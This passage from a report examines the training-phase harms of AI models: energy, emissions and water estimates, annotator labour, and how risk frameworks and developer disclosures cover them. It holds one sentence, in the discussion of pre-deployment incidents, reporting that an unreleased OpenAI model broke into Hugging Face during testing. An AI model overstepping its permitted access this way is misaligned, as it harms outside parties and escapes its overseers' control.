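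Olmo 3 also gives the first detailed figures for teaching a model to reason at length. The larger reasoning model shares its earlier training stages with a version that answers directly. After those stages, training the reasoning model took another 98 megawatt-hours, 17 times as much as the direct version needed. Generating practice answers for reinforcement learning used 87% of that energy, as the answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). The 98 megawatt-hours is still only about 6% of what the shared stages used.

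### Estimates for larger models

Olmo 3 is small by the standards of leading developers. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2, which the company carried out with a consultancy and ADEME. The model's emissions were 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and its water use was 281,000 cubic metres, with both figures including the impact of making the servers.

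It is unclear whether these totals cover training alone or training and some period of use. Mistral AI presents them as the footprint of training, but also as the model's impacts "after 18 months of usage", as of January 2025, although it had released Large 2 only six months earlier. This ambiguity makes the totals much less useful for comparing the two phases.

For the most powerful models, outsiders usually have to estimate the chip-hours as well. Epoch AI did this for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It estimated 246 million chip-hours from xAI's public statements, which are often vague, and assumed that the chips drew three quarters of their 700-watt maximum on average:

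246 million × 0.7 kilowatts × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 315 million kilowatt-hours

Epoch AI estimates that training used 310 gigawatt-hours, about 218 times the energy for pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model. xAI's data centre ran largely on gas turbines, which emit about 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so emissions come to roughly 150,000 tonnes. The estimate of 750 million litres of water is weaker, because three quarters of it assumes that the site's cooling uses water at the average rate for data centres.

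AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* reports an estimate about half as high, from researchers at Stanford who put Grok 4's training emissions at 72,816 tonnes. Both figures are more than 130 times the 552 tonnes estimated for GPT-3. Neither includes the experiments done to develop Grok 4, which could have used several times as much energy as the final training run.

### The argument that operation uses more

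Weidinger and colleagues concluded only that operating a language model "may" use more energy than training it, and they acknowledged that robust data was lacking. They relied on two company statements taken from Patterson's paper. Amazon Web Services said that inference made up 90% of the demand for machine learning in its cloud, and Nvidia said that it made up 80–90% of all machine-learning workload.

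The statements, even if accurate, were weak evidence about language model developers. Amazon rents computers to thousands of businesses, many of which run finished models and never train a large one. In 2021 most of those models handled tasks such as recommending products or recognising images. A shop that uses a small recommendation model all year will do far more inference than training, but its usage is little guide to that of a company that spends billions on developing new models.

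Workload statistics can also count part of training as inference, because models generate practice answers during reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, generating these answers took 909,581 chip-hours across the whole project, or 11% of the total excluding synthetic data.

The Epoch AI figures given earlier are better evidence. Research and training outweighed inference at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in 2025, and the two were about equal at OpenAI in 2025.

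These figures measure computing or spending, and the split for energy could differ because idle chips draw less power. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, for example, the chips that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time and drew 130 to 220 watts, compared with about 600 watts for those generating answers. Over the whole project, however, experiments accounted for similar shares of chip-hours (82.2%) and chip energy (80.9%).

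So the 2021 expectation was probably wrong for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in 2025, while OpenAI's 2025 figures are too close to tell. It may still be right for AI as a whole, because many companies run models that others trained. But it is least accurate for the developers most likely to use the taxonomy.

### What a figure per query includes

Comparing the phases for a single model requires a figure for the energy used per answer. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed one from a large company. It reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of energy, caused 0.03 grams of emissions and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, and the rest of the energy went to other server parts, idle machines kept in reserve,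 and the building.

The study covers operation more fully than most earlier ones, which often measured only the chips. Measured that way, and only at Google's most efficient data centres, the same prompt would have appeared to use 0.10 watt-hours. But the study excludes training, outside networks and users' own devices, and three of its other choices also affect the result:

- **Clean-energy purchases.** Google subtracts the carbon-free electricity it buys, which lowers its 2024 carbon intensity from 345 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. With the average for the local grids, the prompt's emissions would be about 0.09 grams, roughly three times as high.
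- **Water at power stations.** The 0.26 millilitres cover only cooling at the data centre. At the Texas rate of 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour, power generation would add 0.31 millilitres and more than double the total.
- **The median.** If nine prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and a tenth uses 10, the median is 0.24 but the average is 1.2. Multiplying Google's median by the number of prompts could therefore greatly understate the total.

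Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few unusually demanding prompts can distort an average. The median makes sense for describing a typical user's prompt, but a comparison with training requires the average.

Their figure of 0.26 millilitres is also far smaller than the 45 millilitres that Mistral AI reports for a 400-token reply. More efficient equipment may explain some of the gap. But Mistral AI's figure includes water used upstream, for instance in making servers, so the two figures cover different things.

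### The break-even number of queries

Dividing the energy of training by the energy of one query gives the number of queries at which operation has used as much as training:

break-even queries = training energy ÷ energy per query

The same formula works for emissions. The first two rows below use emissions from the same model in both phases. The Grok 4 rows use energy and combine its training estimate with figures for other companies' chatbots, because xAI has not published one for Grok:

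| Model trained | Training | Each query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 52 tonnes | 0.0068 grams | 7.7 billion |
| Mistral Large 2 | 20,400 tonnes | 1.14 grams | 18 billion |
| Grok 4, with Google's figure | 310 gigawatt-hours | 0.24 watt-hours | 1.3 trillion |
| Grok 4, with a ChatGPT estimate | 310 gigawatt-hours | 0.3 watt-hours | 1.0 trillion |

The ChatGPT estimate comes from Epoch AI, which considers it rather high for ordinary questions but too low for very long ones. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives a more recent figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot. That figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so dividing by it would count training twice.

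The number of queries is hard to interpret without knowing how popular the model is. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each of them sent 20 messages a week, at 0.3 watt-hours a message, they would take about a year to use as much energy as training Grok 4 did. A service with 50 million equally active users would take 20 years, and its developer would have replaced the model long before then.

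Counting the energy used in experiments delays the point at which using a model has consumed as much energy as developing it. If development took ten times as much energy as the final training run, the service with a billion users would need ten years to use that much. Agents reach this point sooner because their long tasks, with many steps, use more energy. If an agent's task used 30 watt-hours, about 10 billion tasks would use as much energy as Grok 4's final run.

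The break-even point also depends on how a company serves the model. The Allen Institute tested OLMo 2 7B with 2,400 real prompts, varying how fast they arrived. The break-even point was about 1 billion queries when prompts arrived once a second, and 21 billion when they arrived all at once, because the chip could process many of them together. Both figures are probably too high, because the test measured only the chip's power during inference, while the training figure included the building's overhead.

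For Mistral Large 2, the break-even point also depends on the type of harm. It is 18 billion replies for emissions, 6.2 billion for water and 4.1 billion for the depletion of metals and minerals. If Mistral AI's totals already include some use of the model, all three numbers should be lower.

The answers vary too widely to support a general rule about which phase uses more energy. A developer could work it out for its own model, because it knows the training energy and the number of queries.

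### A small share can be a large amount

Even if inference accounted for 90% of a company's energy use, the 10% used for training would still matter if the company's total were large enough.

OpenAI's disclosures give an idea of the scale of this energy use. Epoch AI reports that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity averaged 1.1 gigawatts over the year and the computers drew three quarters of that, they used about 7.2 terawatt-hours. If half of that went to research and training, it would be about 3.6 terawatt-hours. That is less than 1% of what the world's data centres used in 2024, but about as much as 340,000 American homes use in a year.

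Nearly any single source of pollution can look unimportant as a percentage of the world total. According to Ostrovsky, data centres cause less than 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions, and AI accounts for only part of that. This small share is a good reason not to treat AI as a main cause of climate change today, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a particular training run is worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 emitted about as much as 10,800 Americans do in a year.

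### Grids, air and water near the data centre

Air pollution and water shortages do their damage locally, unlike greenhouse gases. To power Colossus, the Memphis data centre that trained Grok 4, xAI installed gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived.

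Water use has to be judged against the local supply too. Grok 4's estimated 750 million litres would fill about 300 Olympic swimming pools. Using that much might have little effect on a city beside a large river, but a dry region could have to take it from farms or households. Google says its new data centres in places with severe water stress will use air cooling in normal operation, which saves local water. The company says it uses water elsewhere because water cooling takes less energy. An assessor who looked only at water or only at energy could recommend a change that made the other worse.

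Training can strain a power grid in a way that a yearly total of energy use doesn't show. While training OLMo 2 7B, each chip drew more than 600 watts, but this fell to just over 100 watts whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model. If 100,000 chips did this together, demand would drop by about 50 megawatts almost at once and then jump back. Generators can't always follow such changes, and the ones that respond fastest generally burn fossil fuels. Developers can reduce the problem by saving copies without stopping the whole run.

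The effect on electricity bills is less clear. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less than the US average in states with many data centres, perhaps because utilities could spread the fixed cost of the grid over more sales. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers blame faulty demand forecasts instead. None of this evidence separates the effect of training models from the effect of running them.

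Developers have more freedom to reduce local harm in training than in operation. Chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, but nobody is waiting for each step of a training run, so developers can train where electricity is clean and water is plentiful. The Allen Institute trained one early model on a Finnish supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power, and counted the 149 megawatt-hours it used as causing no emissions. Training a near-identical model elsewhere used 114 megawatt-hours and caused 70 tonnes of emissions. A risk assessment before training could prompt developers to choose a cleaner location, but one that covers only operation gives them no reason to consider it.

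### Efficiency and rebound

Developers have greatly reduced the energy that models use to answer prompts. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, mostly because of better models. If this continued and people used AI no more than before, operating the models would soon take a trivial amount of energy.

But greater efficiency can lead people to use a technology more, which economists call a rebound effect. When use grows enough to raise total resource consumption, they call it Jevons' paradox. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues warned that cheaper training could encourage developers to build larger models.

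Total energy use has grown. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and Ostrovsky concludes that larger models and greater demand have outweighed efficiency savings. Google's total emissions have also grown, despite its efficiency work. However, its emissions from purchased electricity fell between 2023 and 2024 while its electricity consumption grew, although this is after subtracting clean-energy purchases.

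Growth alone doesn't prove that efficiency caused it. Better models would have attracted more users even if each answer had stayed just as expensive. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to estimate how much people would have used AI without the savings, and none of these figures provides that estimate.

Some of the savings in operation also come from using more energy in training. Developers can train a small model on far more text than usual, so that it performs as well as a larger one but uses less energy to run. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B emitted 420 tonnes, compared with 62 for the older and larger Llama 2 13B. In the Allen Institute's most efficient test, the newer model emitted 3.7 grams per 2,400 prompts instead of 11.3. At that rate, it would have to answer about 113 billion prompts to make up for the extra 358 tonnes. The exact number is doubtful because Meta used different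 assumptions to calculate emissions for different models. An assessment that covered only operation would count the saving but not the 358 tonnes.

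## How later frameworks kept, narrowed or widened the scope

Later lists have only partly reversed the exclusion of training-phase harms. Most now include the energy used in training, and a few include annotators, but nearly all still omit the people who mine the metals and make the chips.

### DeepMind's revision in 2023

The 2023 evaluation framework by Weidinger and colleagues, which has three layers and includes advice to survey annotators, shares several authors with the 2021 taxonomy. For the framework, they merged earlier lists of harms, including their own and the one by Solaiman and colleagues. The merged list has a separate entry for exploitative labour practices in building AI systems. Its example is annotators' exposure to toxic audio and video, which they mark as having actually happened.

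In Weidinger and colleagues' list of harms, environmental damage now includes damage from developing models as well as deploying them. However, their example is carbon emissions from widespread use, which they mark as hypothetical. The list has no entry for mining or chip-making. They present it as groundwork for a survey of existing tests, not as a new argument about scope.

That survey found that tests were especially scarce for three of the six areas of harm, including the one that covers both annotators and the environment. For tests of the model itself, the energy measure the paper mentions is energy use at inference. The 2023 list therefore included annotators and training emissions, but a developer might not find a ready-made way to assess either.

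More testing can also mean more annotation. Weidinger and colleagues treat human judgement as the standard for assessing most kinds of harm, because somebody has to decide whether an answer is offensive or misleading. They acknowledge that this work can expose annotators to harm and that many have precarious jobs. They suggest paying annotators fairly, and by time instead of by task, but mainly to get better data.

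### From "operating" to "development and operation"

The AI Risk Repository, a collection of risk lists run largely from MIT and published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026, has the best record of how the wording changed. Slattery and colleagues retrieved 17,288 records, asked experts for more, and ended up with 74 frameworks containing 1,725 risks. To sort the risks by subject, they took an existing list, tried to fit a sample of risks into it, and changed the list where the risks didn't fit.

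They started from DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, partly because it and its sister papers were among the most cited. By November 2025 the 2021 version had 1,106 citations, more than any other framework in the collection. The supplementary notes show what happened to the two most relevant entries:

| Stage | Environment | Closest entry to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 taxonomy | Environmental harms from operating LMs | Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality |
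| After 100 risks | Environmental damage | Unchanged |
| After 200 risks | Environmental harm | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |

After sorting the remaining 577 risks then in the database, the team wrote a definition for each entry. They defined environmental harm as harm from the "development and operation" of AI systems, including the materials and carbon footprint of their hardware. This reversed two of the 2021 exclusions, at least for environmental harm.

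The notes don't explain this change, but they record that the team also drew on the 2021 and 2023 DeepMind papers when it revised names and descriptions after the first round. The 2023 paper uses the label "Environmental damage" and also mentions development, so it is a likely source of the wider scope.

A longer description in the notes covers the electricity used in training, the water that cools data centres, and metals such as nickel, cobalt and lithium. It treats the metals as an environmental burden and doesn't mention the people who mine them.

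### Where annotators ended up

Annotators' working conditions did not get their own category. The nearest one, on inequality and employment quality, covers the effects of "widespread use of AI", such as automated jobs and "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers". The public website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives nearly the same definition. An annotator who falls ill before anyone uses the model doesn't fit this category well. The toxic content category doesn't cover this case either, because it is about AI that exposes its users to such content.

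The supplementary notes go further than the definition, stating that generative AI companies have a history of exploiting refugees, prisoners and people on low incomes for crowdwork. But the notes present this as an example of workers accepting worse conditions because AI threatens to replace them. That is a doubtful explanation of low pay in annotation, and economic collapse is a more likely one for the Venezuelans whom Posada interviewed.

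Annotators have no category, and the number of frameworks that mention them doesn't explain why. The notes cite three documents for exploitative crowdwork, whereas only two of the 74 documents discuss AI welfare (whether AI systems themselves could suffer), which has its own category.

Slattery and colleagues had a practical reason to treat AI welfare and crowdwork differently. AI welfare fitted nowhere on their starting list, so it needed a new category, whereas they could file crowdwork under job quality. The starting list therefore influenced the result. It already had an environmental entry, which needed only a few more words to include training, but it had no entry on annotators that they could widen.

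This is the report's best evidence so far that gaps in a checklist carry over into later work, but it is only one case, and the gap for training energy did close.

A newer list has a similar imbalance. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe the categories that their auditing company uses. "Environmental Impact" is one of the ten main categories, but none is named after labour.

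Their way of handling gaps would be useful elsewhere, though. They list three ways a system can leak personal data but have designed tests for only two, and they keep the third in the entry, marked as having no test. An assessor could list harms to annotators in the same way.

### What "before deployment" counts

Slattery and colleagues also classified the timing of the 1,480 risks for which the source gave enough information. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. The other 25% spanned both periods or had no stated time.

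Training-phase harms probably get much less than 13% of the attention in these lists, because "before deployment" describes when a risk arises, and the harm may come later. One of their examples is a coding error made during development that leaves a model open to attack, which harms people who rely on the finished model. In the terms used earlier for GPT-3, training causes this harm but is not where it happens.

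Governance failure has the largest share of risks before deployment, at 40%, followed by security weaknesses at 23% and unreliable performance at 22%. None of these categories is mainly about workers or the environment.

The 13% also leaves out many harms that do occur in training. Slattery and colleagues quote a source on the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need. They put it under "other" because the need arises both before and after deployment. The two most relevant categories divide as follows:

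| Category | Before deployment | After deployment | Both or unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 15% | 38% | 46% |
| Inequality and employment quality | 11% | 74% | 15% |
| All risks | 13% | 62% | 25% |

The environmental and employment categories each contain about 4% of the risks, or roughly 60. On those figures, about nine environmental risks and seven employment risks fall before deployment. Together they make up about 8% of the roughly 190 pre-deployment risks, and a few of the seven employment risks may not concern annotators.

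Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to risks after deployment could hide threats that arise during development. They cite work on extreme risks from dangerous models to support this, and paying more attention to those risks during development would not necessarily help annotators.

The repository's search excluded works about a single kind of risk, so it could not have included a study only about annotators or data-centre emissions. Its counts are therefore good evidence of what general lists include, but not of whether anyone studies the harms those lists leave out. The repository also contains all three papers by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so one group's choices count three times. It classifies no risks in the first two papers as occurring before deployment, but some in the 2023 paper.

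The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the same classification to reported incidents. A version that includes incidents from 2025 places only 2% of them before deployment. It assigns 426 incidents, or 35%, to malicious actors, which implies a total of about 1,200 incidents, with roughly 24 before deployment.

This is weak evidence that training does little harm. An incident database includes only events that somebody notices and reports. A deepfake scam has a victim, a date and often a police report. Fraud and similar manipulation account for 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors. Two years of unpaid waiting, or a few extra tonnes of carbon dioxide, rarely produce an event that anyone would report as an incident.

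Some of the 24 might not involve workers or the environment either. For instance, when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during testing, it harmed another company before deployment.

### The scope of official documents

Official bodies differ in which harms they include, even where they define risk similarly. NIST's July 2024 profile of generative AI lists twelve risks, including the environmental impact of training and operating models, but none is about annotators. Slattery and colleagues likewise classify the profile as covering environmental harm but not employment quality.

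The profile has an entry on the value chain, but it deals mainly with outside components and data of uncertain origin, which could make a system less trustworthy. It doesn't cover injuries to the people who made the parts.

The profile's environmental entry may be dropped. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to climate change from its main AI risk framework, which the profile accompanies.

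The International AI Safety Report has become narrower. Its interim 2024 edition and full 2025 edition both covered environmental harm. The 2025 edition discussed emissions from making hardware as well as from running it. It also described "ghost work" in poorer countries, though in its discussion of the global divide in AI research and not as a separate risk.

The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems and drops the environmental section. Bengio and colleagues still describe data labelling when they explain how developers build a model, but none of the risk sections is about harm to the people who do this work. The section on the labour market concerns workers whose jobs AI may change or replace.

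A narrower report can examine the risks it covers in more depth, and governments have good reason to want that for cyber attacks or biological weapons. But a reader who compares the two editions could mistake the change of scope for a drop in environmental risk.

The EU treats energy and systemic risk separately. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's energy consumption, but it allows estimates and exempts some open models. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form with an entry for the energy used in training. Developers provide this information to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

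Developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risk, which the Act ties to risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The code requires them to always assess four such risks, the same four as in OpenAI's governance framework: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The code also lists the environment among the subjects developers should consider when they look for further systemic risks, but the risk would still have to come from what the model can do. A chatbot that helped someone poison a river might qualify, but the electricity used to train it probably would not. A developer may therefore have to document its training energy without ever assessing it as a systemic risk.

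The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the widest definition. Since 2024 it has defined an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain harms. These include injury to health, breaches of labour rights, and harm to communities or the environment.

An annotator who develops PTSD while labelling data for a filter clearly fits this definition. A miner's injury could also fit, but only if "indirectly" covers harms several suppliers back. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists similar harms but requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system, so it may not cover an annotator who falls ill while every system works as intended.

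The table shows how far each document covers the three harms that the 2021 scope statement set aside:

| Document | Annotator labour | Hardware supply chains | Training energy, emissions and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, in its own entry | No entry | Yes, as environmental damage |
| Slattery and colleagues, 2026 | Only in the notes on employment quality | Environmental effects only | Yes |
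| NIST profile, 2024 | No entry | No entry for harm in production | Yes |
| Safety Report, 2025 | In part, as "ghost work" | In part, as manufacturing emissions | Yes |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Not as a risk | Not as a risk | Not as a risk |
| EU AI Act, model documentation | No | No | Energy only |
| EU code, four named systemic risks | No | No | No |
| OECD incident definition | Yes, if it harms health or breaches labour rights | Arguably | Yes, if it harms the environment |

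The OECD definition is short but covers annotator labour, hardware supply chains and energy use. However, it is meant for reporting, and by itself it doesn't oblige developers to look for such incidents or contractors to admit to them.

### How experts rated environmental harm

Most of these documents don't rank the harms they list, so an entry for training energy could reflect deep concern or just thoroughness. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 categories in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

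For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations took no extra measures and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. The top level, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial loss, or devastation on the scale of a continent.

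Even with practical measures in place, the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of reaching that level. It was one of only five risks that stayed above 10%. The others included dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyber attacks, also at 12%. One expert expected large models and their infrastructure to keep consuming energy and straining resources. Without extra measures, however, environmental harm was not among the five risks with the highest average severity.

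The 12% figure deserves some caution. Only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any category, compared with 163 for lack of transparency. People who choose to specialise in a risk may also worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a field often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy.

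The answer also depends on which part of the scale an expert had in mind. At the illustrative $200 of damage per tonne used earlier, 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would do $100 billion of damage. Emitting that much would take about 3,300 training runs the size of Grok 4's, or five years of all AI activity at 100 million tonnes a year. One expert could therefore call these emissions catastrophic because of their cost, while another could rate them much lower because their effect on ecosystems would fall far short of continental devastation.

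The category also combines training, operation and hardware, so readers can't tell from the rating which of them worried the experts. The rating does suggest that people who study AI risk consider environmental harm serious enough to assess.

The study is less informative about annotators, because it had no separate question about them. The inequality and unemployment category also stayed above 10%, at 11%, but most of that category is about automation. Of the 211 experts whose region Saeri and colleagues report, 167 were in Europe or North America and two were in Africa, where much annotation takes place.

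The severity scale would also have made some harms to annotators look small. Severe injuries without loss of life count as "minor" physical harm, the second-lowest of the five levels. An expert who judged the same working conditions as rights violations affecting thousands of people could have rated them "substantial", one level higher.

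## What developers report, and whether scope explains the gaps

Excluding a harm from a taxonomy does the most damage if developers then stop examining that harm. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing what developers publish about annotators and energy with what they publish about harms the 2021 taxonomy covered, such as bias.

### A count of 186 release reports

The largest such count is in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It covers what 54 developers published when they released 186 models between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025, along with 248 later sources, such as papers and leaderboards, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. It scores all this material on the seven base-system categories of Solaiman and colleagues, which include environmental impact and the labour of annotation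 and content moderation.

A report scores 0 if it doesn't mention a category or makes only a generic remark about it, 1 if it vaguely mentions an evaluation, 2 if it gives concrete results, and 3 if it also describes the method well enough for readers to understand or repeat it. The rule for the environment is more lenient, and a developer gets 1 for naming its chips and their running time, even if it never mentions the environment, because a reader could estimate energy use from them. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them independently judged the same item, they agreed exactly in 85% of 390 cases.

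Labour scored above zero in only 15 of the 186 reports, or 8.06%. Judging by the developers' averages, all 15 came from six developers: Google, OpenAI, Cohere, Alibaba, the Allen Institute for AI and BigScience, the project behind BLOOM. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the most consistently reported category, and half of the reports covered it.

The average environmental score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The first figure rests on four models, so a different score for one of them could have moved it by as much as 0.75. The second means that 11 models earned two points between them. Yearly averages, with each quarter weighted by its number of models, are steadier. The table leaves out the seventh category, financial cost:

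| Category | Covered by the 2021 taxonomy | Average, 2022 (17 reports) | Average, 2025 to September (47 reports) | Reports scoring 0, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Yes | 0.94 | 0.57 | 67% |
| Sensitive content | Yes | 1.12 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | Yes | 0.94 | 0.68 | 65% |
| Privacy | Yes | 0.18 | 0.23 | 83% |
| Environment | Operation only | 1.71 | 0.23 | 59% |
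| Annotation and moderation labour | No | 0.35 | 0.06 | 92% |

Part of the decline in environmental reporting could come from a change in which developers released models. The odds of a higher environmental score were about four times as high for non-profit developers as for companies, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 16 times. But Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same developer and found that reporting had declined. Some of the study's co-authors helped to build models in the sample.

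Scores at release can also understate what a developer eventually discloses. Mistral AI averaged zero for the environment across 11 releases, yet it later published the life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2 described earlier. Researchers can still use a late report, but customers get it after they have chosen a model.

### What outsiders can't find out alone

Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. This comparison overstates the gap, because a developer's release report gets a zero for every category it skips, whereas an outside study is scored only on the categories it covers. Release reports that addressed bias at all averaged just over 2 in that category.

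Outsiders still evaluate a great deal that developers don't. The dataset contains 1,388 outside results on sensitive content, because anyone with access to a model can send it prompts and count the offensive replies. It contains 154 outside results on environmental impacts and none on labour.

An outsider can measure the energy an open model uses to answer a question by running it on their own machine. Outsiders have produced 18 results on the environmental impact of Google's models, some of which the public can download, and none on Anthropic's, which are not available to download. Even for an open model, an outsider can't rerun the original training to see how much power it drew, so they need to know the chip-hours, the power per chip and the location. The developer may not know the location either. One interviewee complained that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code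 of their data center". Without the location, it is hard to work out how polluting the electricity was.

Outsiders can learn even less from a model's answers about the people who labelled its data. They would need to know how many there were, which countries they worked in, what tasks they did and what they were paid. The union survey and the lawsuits described earlier provide some of this for particular vendors, but they rarely link a worker to a particular model. Reuel and colleagues searched only for evaluations of models, and the only papers they included were peer-reviewed, so their search could have missed other research on annotators. But they found no evaluation that covered annotators' labour, so a customer comparing two models has no outside evidence about the labour behind either.

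### Four large developers

The four best-known American developers differ more than the overall averages suggest:

| Developer | Release reports | Labour | Environment | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| Google | 15 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Meta | 8 | 0.00 | 2.75 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 1.47 | 1.29 |

These are averages over several years of releases, so they describe each company's record up to September 2025, not its current practice. The seven categories leave out mining and chip-making, so a developer can earn an environmental point by naming its chips without considering who made them.

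Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) runs to more than 200 pages and includes a short section on annotators, headed "Crowd workers". Anthropic says it engages people through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model in tests. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and commit to safe workplaces in every location, and that its procurement contracts set out wellness standards for these workers.

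The section doesn't name the platforms or countries, or give the number of workers or the lowest wage. It also doesn't report whether anyone checks that the platforms follow the contracts, or what any checks have found. On the scale above it would probably score 0, or 1 at best, because it describes a purchasing policy and reports no results. But if the contracts contain standards on pay and exposure, Anthropic could publish those standards without new research.

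The same card's section on training describes where the data came from, but not the chips or the electricity. The table of contents lists no section on hardware, energy or emissions. It does list tests for social bias and political even-handedness, and a chapter of more than 25 pages on the model's welfare. Part of that chapter examines signs of distress in the model during training. Anthropic's card therefore extends beyond the operating phase to possible harm to the model in training, but it gives no comparable findings about the people who took part in that training.

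Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review of the new card, Mowshowitz (2026) found "no meaningful differences" in the card's summary of training, so the lines on crowd workers have probably changed little.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses companies instead of individual releases. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose information, regardless of what that information shows. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

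Some of the fall in scores reflects changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition set stricter standards for several indicators and added companies, including the two lowest scorers. But six companies that the index had also scored the year before all lost points, from 2 for Amazon and 5 for Anthropic to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral AI.

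AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is a clearer example of a company disclosing less, because no change in the test can explain the drop. In 2024 it reported that training its model used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The emissions range was too wide to be much use, but the energy figure was fairly precise. In 2025 the company published neither figure, although its total score of 66 was still among the top three.

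The index has covered labour from the start. One indicator in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, carried over from 2023, was whether a developer disclosed the wages it paid for data work. Several companies answered the labour questions in 2024 by saying they used no human labour to create their training data. The 2025 edition moved labour into a group of 12 indicators on acquiring data, including one on the instructions given to data workers. A separate group of nine covers computing, including energy use and environmental impact. Wan and colleagues found that training data and computing were among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

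According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted their own reports for the index, while the index's staff compiled Anthropic's from public information. Companies that submitted reports generally scored higher, so effort accounts for part of the difference in scores. But Anthropic satisfied nearly every indicator that OpenAI did, and some that OpenAI didn't, so whether a company submits a report is an imperfect guide to what it makes public.

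### The reasons interviewees gave

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at companies, to find out why developers leave things out. They kept the interviewees anonymous, so readers can't match an answer to a developer's record.

One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that firms report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that their company played down its work on bias in the current political climate. A university researcher said instead that firms are silent on bias because it depends so heavily on context that suitable tests don't exist.

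Interviewees spoke of neglect and difficulty more than fear when discussing labour. One thought labour deserved more attention, and another considered it of the highest importance because the work affects people across the world unequally. A third wanted ways for people without technical training to add their experiences to the record. Several complained about the lack of good methods, and one said designing a new evaluation framework was extremely time-consuming.

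By contrast, interviewees said that sensitive content was easier to define and measure, at least within one culture, and that companies worried a toxic reply could damage their reputation.

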